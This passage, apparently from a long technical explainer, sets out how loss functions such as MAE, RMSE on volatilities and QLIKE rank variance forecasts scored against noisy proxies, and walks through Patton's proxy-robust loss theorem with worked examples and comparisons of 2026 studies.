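Some users can measure what a forecast earns them instead of using a statistical loss. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* uses both approaches, on the grounds that every loss function is imperfect. It ranks forecasts by squared, absolute and QLIKE losses and, as a supplement, by the returns of option portfolios built from the forecasts. (QLIKE is based on the ratio of the proxy to the forecast, and the true variance minimises its expected value.)

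Academic researchers often do not know who will use their forecasts. In that case, Patton observes, they usually look for the forecast closest on average to the true variance, and MAE against squared returns cannot identify it.

### Two attempts at a repair

One possible fix is to rescale the proxy. If returns are normal, dividing each squared return by 0.455 gives a quantity whose median is the true variance, so the true variance becomes the forecast that minimises expected MAE. Patton warns that such corrections require an assumption about the entire distribution of returns, whereas squared error needs only an unbiased proxy. If the researcher assumes normal returns but they actually follow a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the best forecast under MAE is about $0.75\sigma_t^2$, which is much closer to the true variance than the $0.34\sigma_t^2$ obtained without rescaling but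 still a quarter too low.

The other fix is to use a better proxy, such as realised variance, whose less skewed distribution reduces the bias. Even perfect measurement would not always remove the bias, because the day's integrated variance is itself unpredictable. Suppose the calm day in the earlier central bank example has a 60% chance instead of 50%. The conditional variance is then 2.88, but the forecast that minimises MAE is the calm day's 0.64, even if the researcher can measure the day's variance exactly.

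If the logarithm of the day's variance is normally distributed around its forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median is about 12% below the mean. This bias is small compared with the one from using squared returns, but it may be larger than the difference between two good models.

### MAE beside QLIKE in recent studies

Several studies from 2026 report both MAE and QLIKE, and the two measures agree more closely in some studies than in others. *Structured SDEs for Realized GARCH* forecasts integrated variance for 17 stock indices, using realised variance from five-minute returns as the proxy. Its proposed model has the lowest MAE, computed on variances, for all 17 indices and the lowest QLIKE for 15.

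On the other two indices, the EURO STOXX 50 and India's NIFTY 50, the proposed model's MAE is 21% and 31% below that of its nearest competitor, but its QLIKE is the worst of the six models. Forecasts that are too low could produce this pattern, because QLIKE penalises them heavily, but so could a handful of very poor forecasts. Comparing the average forecast with the average realised variance would help to tell these explanations apart. In either case, the 17 wins out of 17 under MAE are weaker evidence for the model than the 15 under QLIKE.

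*Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* forecasts daily volatility, which it estimates from the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. It computes MAE on volatilities and QLIKE on their squares, and averages both over eight stock indices. Its proposed model is a neural network that adjusts the forecasts of a HAR model, which is a regression of volatility on its recent daily, weekly and monthly values. Among the seven main models, the proposed one has the lowest QLIKE at all three horizons (one, five and 22 days ahead), but the lowest MAE only at five days. A neural network without the HAR component has a lower MAE at one day, and the plain HAR model has a lower MAE at 22 days. These two MAE gaps are only about 0.2%, so they are weak evidence of which model is better under either score.

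MAE and QLIKE rank six models in the same order in *On options-driven realized volatility forecasting* (Fan, Wang and Ye, 2026). The paper forecasts the logarithm of the S&P 500's realised variance and computes MAE on the logs. The models are a HAR regression and five versions of it that add a volatility measure derived from option prices. The agreement is reassuring but not very surprising, because all the models are variants of one regression fitted to logs, and any tendency to forecast too low probably affects them all by a similar amount. The test also covers only the first half of 2020, which includes the Covid crash. The paper bases its significance tests on MAE, but this matters less than it would if the rankings had differed.

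*Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which forecasts the annualised volatility of eleven stocks, uses QLIKE as its main criterion and keeps MAE only in its archived results. It also cautions that using QLIKE does not prove that the paper's proxy, a smoothed estimate from daily opening, high, low and closing prices, is unbiased.

The choice between the median and the mean also comes up before scoring. Many neural forecasters output a distribution for the next value, which the researcher has to reduce to a single number. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* uses the mean of each distribution, because volatility is skewed and its median lies below its mean. *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series* (2026) trains a network to simulate future values and applies it to the realised variance of the S&P 500. A forecaster can take either the mean or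 the median of these simulations. Taking the median would probably improve the network's MAE, but it would make the variance forecasts worse.

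## Root mean squared error on variances and on volatilities

Squared errors favour the mean instead of the median, so root mean squared error (RMSE) avoids the problem that makes mean absolute error unreliable. But two different scores share the name:

$$\text{RMSE on variances} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\hat\sigma_t^2 - h_t\right)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE on volatilities} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\hat\sigma_t - \sqrt{h_t}\right)^2}$$

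The root mean squared error (RMSE) on variances takes only one square root, after averaging the squared errors, so it ranks forecasts of one series in the same order as mean squared error (MSE). On average, noise in an unbiased proxy for the true variance does not change this ranking.

The RMSE on volatilities takes the square roots of the forecast and the proxy before subtracting. Patton calls the squared version MSE-SD (for standard deviation) and notes that researchers use it to reduce the influence of extreme days by shrinking the largest values. The RMSE on volatilities is also in the same units as the return, which are easier to interpret than squared percent. But taking the roots before subtracting changes which forecast scores best.

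### Why taking roots first lowers the best forecast

When the proxy is the squared return, its root is the absolute return. Write $s = \sqrt{h}$ for the volatility forecast. Given what is known the day before, its expected squared error is

$$E\left(|r_t| - s\right)^2 = \sigma_t^2 - 2s\,E|r_t| + s^2$$

This is lowest when $s = E|r_t|$, so the best variance forecast is

$$h_t^* = \left(E|r_t|\right)^2 = \sigma_t^2\left(E|z_t|\right)^2$$

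For normal draws, $E|z_t| = \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so the best forecast is about $0.64\sigma_t^2$. For Student's t returns with six degrees of freedom, Patton gives $0.56\sigma_t^2$. The volatilities these forecasts imply are about 20% and 25% below the true volatility $\sigma_t$.

The shortfall is an example of Jensen's inequality. For a square root, the inequality means that the average of the roots is never above the root of the average, because taking roots shrinks large values proportionally more than small ones. The four returns in the earlier example were 0.5%, 1%, 0.2% and 2.5% in absolute size. Their average is 1.05, which squares to 1.10, but the average squared return is 1.885. In general,

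$$\left(E\sqrt{X}\right)^2 = E(X) - \mathrm{Var}\left(\sqrt{X}\right)$$

so the gap equals the variance of the roots, and it grows as the proxy becomes noisier.

The next table gives the expected scores of constant forecasts when returns are normal and the true variance is 1 every day. Both columns follow from the formulas above.

| Variance forecast | Volatility forecast | Expected RMSE on variances | Expected RMSE on volatilities |
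|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.732 | 1.000 |
| 0.355 | 0.596 | 1.554 | 0.636 |
| 0.637 | 0.798 | 1.460 | 0.603 |
| 1 (the true variance) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.636 |
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 1.418 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.732 | 0.862 |

When RMSE is computed on volatilities, a variance forecast of 0.355 has the same expected score as the true variance, and every forecast between the two scores better. The bias is milder than under mean absolute error, where the best forecast is 0.455, but it is still large enough to affect comparisons between serious models. A model whose volatility forecasts are 10% too low has an expected RMSE about 4% below that of a perfect forecaster.

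A researcher who wants to forecast $\sigma_t$ instead of $\sigma_t^2$ has the same problem, since the absolute return is a biased proxy for $\sigma_t$. Dividing absolute returns by 0.80 corrects the bias only if returns are normal, which is also the weakness of rescaling the proxy for mean absolute error. If returns followed the t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the best-scoring variance forecast would still be about 12% too low.

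### Errors on logs and proportional errors

Taking logarithms before squaring the errors makes the bias much larger. The log forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the expected log of the squared return. For normal returns, this is about 1.27 below the log of the true variance, as in the logarithmic regression, so the variance forecast that scores best is $e^{-1.27}\sigma_t^2$, or about $0.28\sigma_t^2$.

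Taking logs reduces the influence of large moves but gives very large influence to days when the price hardly moved. Suppose the true variance and the forecast are both 1. A return of 3% gives a squared log error of about 5, while a return of 0.01% gives about 85. With normal returns, moves of 0.01% or less occur about two days a year. A return of exactly zero makes the score infinite. A forecast of 8% of the true variance gets the same average score as a perfect forecast.

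Proportional squared error, which Patton calls MSE-prop and others call HMSE, has the opposite bias:

$$L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_t) = \left(\frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{h_t} - 1\right)^2$$

Its expected value against squared returns is $\kappa\sigma_t^4/h_t^2 - 2\sigma_t^2/h_t + 1$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis of the draws. This is lowest at $h_t = \kappa\sigma_t^2$, which is three times the true variance for normal returns. As with proportional absolute errors, the penalty for a high forecast is limited. With normal returns, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 2, and a very large forecast scores about 1. Every forecast above the true variance has a lower expected score than the perfect forecast.

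Patton's values for the best forecast, as a multiple of the true variance, are:

| Squared error computed on | Normal returns | t returns (10 d.f.) | t returns (6 d.f.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Volatilities | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Logs | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Ratio of proxy to forecast | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Patton also explains the direction of each bias. Noise in the proxy raises the expected loss by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves as the proxy changes. For errors on volatilities and on logs, the loss curves more sharply when the forecast is high, so noise raises the expected loss more for high forecasts and the best forecast falls below the truth. For proportional errors, the loss curves more sharply when the forecast is low, so the best forecast rises above the truth. For squared error on variances, the curvature is the same for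 every forecast, so noise raises the expected loss equally.

### Averaging RMSEs across assets

Even the RMSE on variances can rank models wrongly when a researcher averages it over several assets. Suppose two models forecast two assets whose returns are normal with a true variance of 1. The noise in squared returns then adds 2 to every MSE.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE against the true variance, asset 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
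| MSE against the true variance, asset 2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Average RMSE against the true variance | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average RMSE against squared returns | 1.580 | 1.562 |
| Average MSE against the true variance | 0.520 | 0.445 |
| Average MSE against squared returns | 2.520 | 2.445 |

Model A has the lower average RMSE against the true variance, but model B has the lower average against squared returns. The noise in squared returns doesn't change which model is better on each asset, but it changes how much each asset counts in the average. Against the true variance, A leads by 0.30 on the first asset and B leads by 0.20 on the second. The noise raises every MSE by 2, which shrinks those leads to 0.07 and 0.11, because the same difference in MSE produces a smaller difference in RMSE when the MSEs are larger.

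The average MSE avoids this problem because the gap between the models stays at 0.075 regardless of the noise. However, the most volatile assets dominate it. Many studies therefore divide each asset's loss by that of a benchmark model and average the ratios, but noise can also reverse the ranking by average ratio. The average ratio of A's MSE to B's is 0.86 without noise and 1.02 with it. A safer way to balance the assets is to divide each one's errors by a constant fixed before the test period, such as the average squared return in the estimation sample. The noise still adds the same amount to both models' scores.

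### When measured volatility is the target

Some researchers forecast realised volatility, the square root of realised variance, instead of the true variance. Realised volatility is observable at the end of the day, so the score compares the forecast with the target itself rather than a noisy estimate of it. The RMSE on volatilities is then a correct score for forecasts of the mean of realised volatility.

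Some users need this forecast. A volatility swap pays the difference between the volatility measured over its life and a level agreed at the start, so its fair level depends on the expected measured volatility. Patton accepts the low forecast for such users, as with mean absolute error.

However, the square of such a forecast is too low for a variance swap, which pays on measured variance. It falls short of the expected variance by the variance of realised volatility.

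Another drawback is that the target depends on how the researcher measures it. A noisier measure gives a lower mean realised volatility, even in the same market, because its square root varies more. With only one return per day, the best forecast of realised volatility is the 0.80$\sigma_t$ derived above. Noise does not shift the mean of realised variance as long as the measure is unbiased. Realised volatility is therefore a more convincing target when it is measured precisely.

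### Seventeen models under both scores

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, from July 2026, uses realised volatility as its target and shows how much the choice of scale can matter. It covers 40 US stocks from 2015 to January 2026, and five currency pairs and five futures contracts from 2009. It computes realised variance from five-minute returns. Eight of the 17 models are econometric, including the HAR regression and Log-HAR, the same regression on log volatility. The other nine are pre-trained networks, used without further training.

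Every model forecasts one, five and 22 days ahead. The econometric models use the latest 1,000 days and update their parameters daily, and most of the networks receive the same 1,000 days as input. Each stock has 1,764 shared forecasts at the one-day horizon, and the currencies and futures have more.

The study computes MSE on volatilities and QLIKE on the squared forecasts. Three extended HAR models forecast variance directly. The study leaves a correction for squaring out of its main results, on the grounds that the correction would use a model's past errors, which a network used without further training does not have.

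An appendix measures the effect by multiplying every variance forecast, including Log-HAR's, by that model's average ratio of realised to forecast variance over its last 250 forecasts. The table shows one-day results for seven of the models over all 50 assets. Scores are relative to Log-HAR, so a value below 1 is better. The MSE column gives the ratio of the average MSEs, and the QLIKE columns give the average of the assets' ratios.

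| Model | MSE on volatilities | QLIKE on squared forecasts | QLIKE after rescaling | Average ratio of realised variance to squared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.151 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 0.986 | 1.057 | 0.996 | 1.209 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 0.987 | 1.065 | 0.991 | 1.223 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.988 | 1.039 | 0.983 | 1.203 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.998 | 0.984 | 1.016 | 1.052 |
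| Log-HAR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| HAR | 1.003 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 1.120 |

Under MSE on volatilities, four pre-trained networks beat Log-HAR by 1 to 2%, while TTM, the smallest network, roughly ties with it. Under QLIKE, TTM is the best of all 17 models, and Chronos-Bolt and Moirai fall behind Log-HAR. After the rescaling, the QLIKE results are much closer to the MSE results, with the same four networks ahead of Log-HAR and TTM behind it. Most of the disagreement between the two losses at this horizon therefore came from the level of the forecasts, not from how well they tracked changes in volatility.

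The models' forecasts differ in level partly because they target different quantities. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 output only nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The study averages these to approximate the mean, but this omits the tails and so gives too low an estimate for a skewed quantity like volatility. Squaring the volatility forecasts to get variances also explains part of the shortfall. The study's figures imply that one-day errors in log volatility have a variance of about 0.08. If those errors were normal, squaring a perfect forecast of mean volatility would give a figure about 8% below the expected variance. This would account for most of Log-HAR's 12.5% shortfall but well under half of the 20% or more for Chronos-Bolt and Moirai.

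Log-HAR can produce a proper variance forecast without any record of past forecasts, because it already estimates the error variance that the correction needs. When the study makes this correction, TTM's one-day-ahead loss goes from 1.6% below Log-HAR's to 1.4% above it. The study points out that a well-calibrated forecast is useful in itself, and TTM gets close to the right level without any adjustment. That is a fair reason to prefer TTM to an uncorrected Log-HAR, but anyone using Log-HAR to forecast variance would presumably make the correction.

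At 22 days, the forecast level explains only part of the differences between models. TTM remains the best model after either adjustment. The larger Chronos-Bolt has an MSE 4% lower than Log-HAR's but a QLIKE 18% higher, and rescaling still leaves its QLIKE 3% higher.

The study averages MSEs rather than RMSEs across assets, so noise cannot reverse the ranking in the way shown earlier, but volatile assets dominate the average. An ARMA model of log volatility has an average MSE 50% above Log-HAR's, almost entirely because of the five futures contracts. On the 40 stocks its MSE is 3% higher, and its average QLIKE ratio is 1.006.

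### RMSE in volatility units on a small sample

*Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (October 2026) reports RMSE in units of daily volatility and QLIKE on variances. It tests whether adding weekend cryptocurrency volatility to a HAR model improves forecasts of Monday's variance. The variance proxy is estimated from each day's opening, high, low and closing prices. The test covers 103 or 104 Mondays per asset from April 2024 to June 2026.

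| Asset | RMSE, HAR | RMSE, with weekend factor | Change in RMSE | QLIKE, HAR | QLIKE, with weekend factor | Change in QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.00547 | 0.00514 | −6% | 0.695 | 0.545 | −22% |
| Gold | 0.00878 | 0.00836 | −5% | 3.182 | 2.845 | −11% |
| US Treasury fund | 0.00104 | 0.00098 | −6% | 0.424 | 0.350 | −17% |

The RMSE of 0.00547 for the S&P 500 means a typical error of about 0.55 percentage points of daily volatility. The two scores agree on all three assets, so the improvement is less likely to come only from the choice of scale.

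Both models forecast the logarithm of variance, and the study converts the forecasts back by taking the exponential, without a correction. If the errors in logs are roughly normal, this gives the median variance, which is below both the mean variance and the square of the mean volatility. Both scores therefore compare forecasts that are probably too low.

This may matter most for gold, whose QLIKE is more than four times that of the S&P 500. The gold series contains days with extremely low estimated variance. A regression on logs gives such days a lot of weight, so they may have pulled the forecasts down on ordinary Mondays. Multiplying each model's forecasts by its own factor, estimated from earlier Mondays, would show how much of the 11% improvement in gold's QLIKE comes from a better forecast level.

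## Loss functions whose ranking survives a noisy proxy

Noise in an unbiased proxy does not, on average, change how squared error on variances ranks forecasts, but it can change the ranking under absolute error and the other forms of squared error. During the 2000s econometricians worked out exactly which loss functions keep their ranking. There are infinitely many, and the best known apart from squared error on variances is QLIKE.

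### What proxy-robust means

Patton calls a loss function robust if it puts any two forecasts in the same order, by expected loss, whether the researcher scores them against the true variance or against a conditionally unbiased proxy. In symbols, the equivalence

$$E\left[L(\sigma_t^2, h_{1t})\right] < E\left[L(\sigma_t^2, h_{2t})\right] \iff E\left[L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_{1t})\right] < E\left[L(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_{2t})\right]$$

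must hold for every pair of forecasts, however imperfect, and for every proxy whose expected value given earlier information is $\sigma_t^2$. Nobody can compute the left-hand side. With a robust loss, a researcher who can estimate only the right-hand side still learns which forecast is better on the left. Only the order has to match, so the proxy may still inflate both scores.

Statisticians also use "robust" in an older sense, for methods that a few extreme observations have little effect on. Patton warns that a loss function that is robust to noise in the proxy will generally not be robust to outliers. The term "proxy-robust" avoids confusing the two senses.

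### From regressions to a condition on the loss

An early result, from Nour Meddahi in 2001, concerned the $R^2$ of the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which is the squared correlation between the proxy and the forecast:

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\sigma_t^2, h_t)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma_t^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(h_t)}$$

The noise in an unbiased proxy is uncorrelated with the forecast, so the forecast has the same covariance with the proxy as with the true variance. The noise raises only $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma_t^2)$, which is the same for every forecast. Every $R^2$ is therefore multiplied by the same factor, about one eighth in the simulated Deutschmark market, and the forecasts' ranking does not change. Patton and Sheppard note that ranking by $R^2$ is equivalent to ranking by MSE if the forecasts are unbiased.

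Hansen and Lunde showed in 2006 that, under some loss functions, replacing the true variance with the squared return can make the probability of choosing an inferior model approach one as the sample grows. Mean absolute error (MAE) is an example. Suppose returns are normal with mean zero and a true variance of 1 every day, and one model always forecasts 1 while another always forecasts 0.455. Scored against squared returns, the low forecast has the smaller MAE in about 84% of 20-day samples and in more than 99.9% of 250-day samples.

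Meddahi's result does not extend to the regression in logs. The log of the proxy is the log of the true variance plus the log of a multiplicative error. Because the proxy is unbiased, that error averages one, but the average of its log can still change from day to day. If returns have fatter tails on turbulent days, the log error is lower on average on the days when good forecasts are high, which can change how the forecasts rank by $R^2$.

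Hansen and Lunde then gave a condition that is enough to make a loss proxy-robust: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the variance,

$$\frac{\partial^2 L(\sigma^2, h)}{\partial(\sigma^2)^2}$$

must not depend on the forecast $h$. This is the curvature that determines the direction of each bias under the different squared errors. It is 2 for squared error on variances, whatever the forecast, but $\sqrt{h}/(2\sigma^3)$ for squared error on volatilities, which rises with the forecast.

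### Patton's theorem

Hansen and Lunde's condition left open whether quite different losses might also work. Patton settled this by finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Forecasters usually start from a user's loss function and derive the best forecast under it. Patton instead started from a user who wants the conditional variance and looked for the losses under which it is the best forecast.

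The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that its only minimum is where the forecast equals the outcome, and that the relevant expected values are finite. Under these conditions a loss is proxy-robust if and only if it has the form

$$L(\hat\sigma^2, h) = \tilde C(h) + B(\hat\sigma^2) + C(h)\,(\hat\sigma^2 - h)$$

Here $C$ is a strictly decreasing function, $\tilde C$ is its antiderivative, and $B$ is any smooth function of the proxy alone.

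The easy half of the proof is to show that every loss of this form works. Take two forecasts and subtract one penalty from the other:

$$L(\hat\sigma^2, h_1) - L(\hat\sigma^2, h_2) = D + \left[C(h_1) - C(h_2)\right]\hat\sigma^2$$

$$D = \tilde C(h_1) - \tilde C(h_2) - C(h_1)h_1 + C(h_2)h_2$$

The term $B(\hat\sigma^2)$ cancels, leaving a linear function of the proxy. The forecaster fixed $h_1$ and $h_2$ before the day began, so $D$ and the slope are already known. The expected value of a linear function depends only on the mean of its variable, and the mean of the proxy given earlier information is $\sigma_t^2$. The expected difference between the two penalties is therefore the same whether they are computed with the proxy or the true variance. This holds on each day, and so on average. The definition requires only that the sign of the difference be preserved, but its size is preserved too.

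The requirement that $C$ be decreasing makes the true variance the winner. Differentiating the loss with respect to the forecast gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = C'(h)\,(\hat\sigma^2 - h)$$

whose expected value is $C'(h)(\sigma_t^2 - h)$. Since $C'(h)$ is negative, the expected loss falls as the forecast rises towards the true variance and increases once the forecast has passed it.

Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2009), in *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models*, point out that some losses give the same ranking with any unbiased proxy but have the wrong forecast as their optimum. With the loss $(\hat\sigma^2 - 2h)^2$, for example, the difference between two forecasts' losses is linear in the proxy, so an unbiased proxy gives the same expected ranking as the true variance. The best forecast under this loss, however, is half the true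 variance. Patton's assumption about where the minimum lies excludes such losses.

The linear difference also explains why a proxy-robust loss is sensitive to outliers. Because $C$ is strictly decreasing, the line has a non-zero slope for any two different forecasts, so a single extreme day can outweigh any number of ordinary ones. For forecasts of 1 and 0.455, a 10% price move (a squared return of 100) shifts the total difference in squared error by 108, while no single day can shift the total difference in absolute error by more than 0.545. So no loss can both limit the influence of extreme days and keep the right order under every unbiased proxy.

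### Why no other form works

The other half of the proof has to rule out every remaining loss. A sketch needs only a very simple proxy.

On days when the true variance equals some number $h$, a forecast of $h$ has the lowest possible loss against the true variance. If the loss is proxy-robust, that forecast must also have the lowest expected loss against every unbiased proxy, so the expected slope of the loss with respect to the forecast must be zero at $h$ for each proxy.

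Now take a proxy with two possible values, $a$ below $h$ and $b$ above it. Its mean is $h$ if $a$ has probability $(b-h)/(b-a)$ and $b$ has probability $(h-a)/(b-a)$. Write $g(x)$ for the slope $\partial L/\partial h$ when the outcome is $x$. The expected slope is zero when

$$(b-h)\,g(a) + (h-a)\,g(b) = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{g(a)}{a-h} = \frac{g(b)}{b-h}$$

This has to hold for every $a$ below $h$ and every $b$ above it, so the ratio must be the same for all outcomes and can depend only on $h$. Call it $C'(h)$. Then $g(x) = C'(h)(x-h)$, and integrating over $h$ gives the form in the theorem, with $B(x)$ as the constant of integration. The ratio has to be negative, since otherwise the true variance would be the worst forecast instead of the best. (The theorem concerns proxies with continuous distributions, but a continuous distribution can come as close as one likes to a two-valued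 one.)

Absolute error fails this test because its slope is +1 or −1 no matter how far the outcome is from the forecast. The ratio therefore shrinks as the outcome moves further away.

### QLIKE and the Gaussian likelihood

If a return is normal with mean zero and variance $h$, its density is

$$f(r_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi h}}\exp\left(-\frac{r_t^2}{2h}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2 gives $\log(2\pi) + \log h + r_t^2/h$. The first term is the same for every forecast and can go. Replacing the squared return with a general proxy leaves

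$$\text{QLIKE}: \quad L(\hat\sigma^2, h) = \log h + \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{h}$$

A low score therefore means the observed return was relatively probable under the forecast variance. Estimating a GARCH model by maximum likelihood with normal draws minimises the same expression over the estimation period.

The ratio falls as the forecast rises, while the logarithm penalizes very large forecasts. The expected loss is $\log h + \sigma_t^2/h$, whose derivative is $(h - \sigma_t^2)/h^2$, so the minimum is at the true variance. Although the derivation began with normal returns, this last step uses only the mean of the proxy and holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Patton relates the theorem to a 1984 estimation result by Gourieroux, Monfort and Trognon, who showed which likelihoods still recover the mean when the assumed distribution is wrong.

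Both MSE and QLIKE fit the theorem's form:

- For MSE, take $C(h) = -2h$, $\tilde C(h) = -h^2$ and $B(\hat\sigma^2) = \hat\sigma^4$. The terms add up to $\hat\sigma^4 - 2h\hat\sigma^2 + h^2$, the squared error.
- For QLIKE, take $C(h) = 1/h$, $\tilde C(h) = \log h$ and $B = 1$. Choosing $B = -\log\hat\sigma^2$ instead gives the other common version, $\hat\sigma^2/h - \log(\hat\sigma^2/h) - 1$.

The two versions of QLIKE differ only by a term that does not depend on the forecast, so they rank forecasts identically. The second is conveniently zero when the forecast equals the outcome, but it is infinite on days when the proxy is exactly zero, as a squared return sometimes is. The first version stays finite on those days.

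The next table again uses normal returns with a true variance of 1, and gives the expected scores of forecasts of 1 and 0.455.

| Score | Forecast 1, against the true variance | Forecast 0.455, against the true variance | Forecast 1, against squared returns | Forecast 0.455, against squared returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE on variances | 0 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| QLIKE, first version | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
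| MSE on volatilities | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MAE on variances | 0 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The QLIKE of the low forecast is the sum of $\log 0.455 = -0.79$ and $1/0.455 = 2.20$, which is 1.41. The noise adds 2 to both MSEs and leaves the gap at 0.30. It doesn't change the level of the first version of QLIKE, because that version is linear in the proxy. With the second version, the perfect forecast would score 1.27 against squared returns and the low one 1.68, so the gap would still be 0.41. The two forecasts change order in the last two rows.

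Of the nine losses that Patton collected from the volatility literature, only MSE on variances and QLIKE are proxy-robust. Patton and Sheppard checked all nine in three simulated markets whose volatility changes during the day, one of them prone to jump-like moves. They used four proxies: the squared daily return, the daily range, and realised variance from 13 or 78 returns a day. Under MSE and QLIKE, the best forecast was always within 1% of the expected integrated variance. Under the other seven losses, with squared daily returns in the jump-prone market, the best forecast ranged from 0.12 to about 20 times that variance.

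### The same problem in the theory of scoring rules

Statisticians had already met this problem in probability forecasts. Tomorrow's outcome, recorded as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, is an unbiased proxy for the chance of rain because its expected value equals that chance. If the chance is 30% and the penalty is the absolute error, a forecaster who announces $p$ expects a penalty of $0.3(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is smallest when $p = 0$. Under squared error, the expected penalty is smallest when $p = 0.3$.

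The theory of scoring rules studies penalties that reward forecasters for stating what they believe. In 1971 Leonard Savage described the penalties that do this for an expected value. They have the form

$$L(x, h) = \varphi(x) - \varphi(h) - \varphi'(h)(x - h)$$

where $\varphi$ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. Draw the curve $\varphi$ and a straight line that touches it at the forecast $h$. The penalty is the vertical gap between the curve and the line at the outcome $x$. With $\varphi(x) = x^2$ the gap is the squared error, and with $\varphi(x) = -\log x$ it is the second version of QLIKE.

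Setting $C = -\varphi'$ turns this expression into Patton's, up to a term that contains only the outcome, and $C$ is decreasing exactly when $\varphi$ is convex. The losses that preserve the ranking of volatility forecasts under noise are therefore the ones for which reporting the true mean minimizes expected loss. One reason the two classes match is that the conditional variance is the conditional mean of every unbiased proxy for it.

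### Forecasts of several assets at once

An investor who holds several assets needs a matrix of variance and covariance forecasts. Laurent and colleagues show that Patton's form carries over, with this matrix in place of $h$ and the derivatives with respect to each of its elements in place of $C(h)$. The sum of squared errors over all elements has this form, with or without positive weights, and so does the Stein loss, which reduces to QLIKE when there is only one asset. Sums of absolute errors do not, and neither do the proportional and logarithmic losses they examine or a distance based on the correlation between the forecast and proxy matrices. In their simulations, losses without this form could still rank models correctly if the proxy was accurate enough, but more similar models required a more accurate proxy. When they compared 16 multivariate GARCH models on three dollar exchange rates,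 inferior models moved above better ones under the losses without this form as the proxy became coarser.

### An unbiased proxy and a mean return near zero

The proof requires the proxy's expected value to equal $\sigma_t^2$. If the expected value is instead $m_t$, the same argument holds with $m_t$ in place of $\sigma_t^2$, so a proxy-robust loss favours forecasts close to $m_t$. For example, if the proxy is 20% too low on average, $0.8\sigma_t^2$ has the lowest expected loss under every loss in Patton's class.

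The proxy's mean has to be right given earlier information, which is stricter than being right over the whole sample. A proxy that is too high in calm periods and too low in turbulent ones could have the correct overall average but would favour forecasts that vary too little.

Patton notes that the results apply unchanged when the target is expected integrated variance, as long as an unbiased realised variance is available.

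Squared returns are an unbiased proxy for the variance only if the expected return is zero. If it is $\mu$, the expected squared return is $\sigma_t^2 + \mu^2$. For an asset with an average return of 0.04% a day and a daily volatility of 1%, the bias is 0.16% of the variance, too small to affect a comparison of forecasts. But the mean return grows in proportion to time, while volatility grows only with its square root, so the bias is about 3% of the variance for returns over a 21-day month and 40% for returns over a 250-day year. Someone forecasting annual variance from squared annual returns has to subtract an estimate of the mean before squaring.

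### A forecast fixed before the day begins

Patton's result holds however poor the forecasts are and however they were made, so errors in a model's estimated parameters do not invalidate the ranking. It does require that the forecast contain no information from the day it predicts, because otherwise the forecast would be related to the noise in the proxy.

Suppose the true variance is 1 and a careless procedure produces the forecast $0.9 + 0.1r_t^2$, which includes some of the day's own squared return. Its MSE against the true variance is 0.02, slightly worse than the 0 of a perfect forecast. Against squared returns, however, its MSE is 1.62, which is better than the true variance's 2. Estimating parameters on a sample that includes the evaluation period, or rescaling all forecasts to match the average realised variance of the test days, leaks the same kind of information in smaller amounts.

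Choosing the test days by their outcomes causes similar trouble. With normal returns and a true variance of 1, the average squared return on the 5% of days with the largest moves is about 5.6. On those days a constant forecast of 5.6 would beat the true variance under every proxy-robust loss. To compare models in turbulent markets, a researcher should select the days by something known beforehand, such as the previous week's volatility. Patton's results still hold for comparisons on days chosen this way.

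### Expected loss and the average over a sample

The theorem concerns expected loss, which researchers estimate from a finite number of days. Laurent and colleagues distinguish three rankings. The true ranking uses expected loss against the true variance, the approximated ranking uses expected loss against the proxy, and the empirical ranking uses average loss against the proxy in the sample. A proxy-robust loss makes the approximated ranking agree with the true one. The empirical ranking can still differ from both by chance, though this becomes less likely as the sample grows, provided the loss series is stable enough for its average to converge.

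How quickly the effect of proxy noise on the ranking fades with sample size depends on how far apart the forecasts are. MSE ranks constant forecasts by how close they are to the average of the proxy. When the true variance is 1 and the proxy is the squared normal return, MSE ranks a forecast of 0.455 above the correct forecast of 1 in about one 20-day sample in five, and in fewer than one 250-day sample in a thousand.

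A forecast of 0.9 is much harder to distinguish from the truth, and it still has a lower MSE than the correct forecast in about 30% of 250-day samples. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 2,200 days, or nearly nine years of trading. If hourly returns were available, scoring the forecasts against the sum of each day's 24 squared returns would reduce this to about 90 days.

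## Realised variance and the daily range as proxies

Noise in a proxy makes forecasts harder to tell apart, and bias makes a proxy-robust loss favour the wrong forecast. Proxies built from intraday prices avoid most of the noise in squared returns, but they have biases that daily squared returns don't.

### How noisy each proxy is

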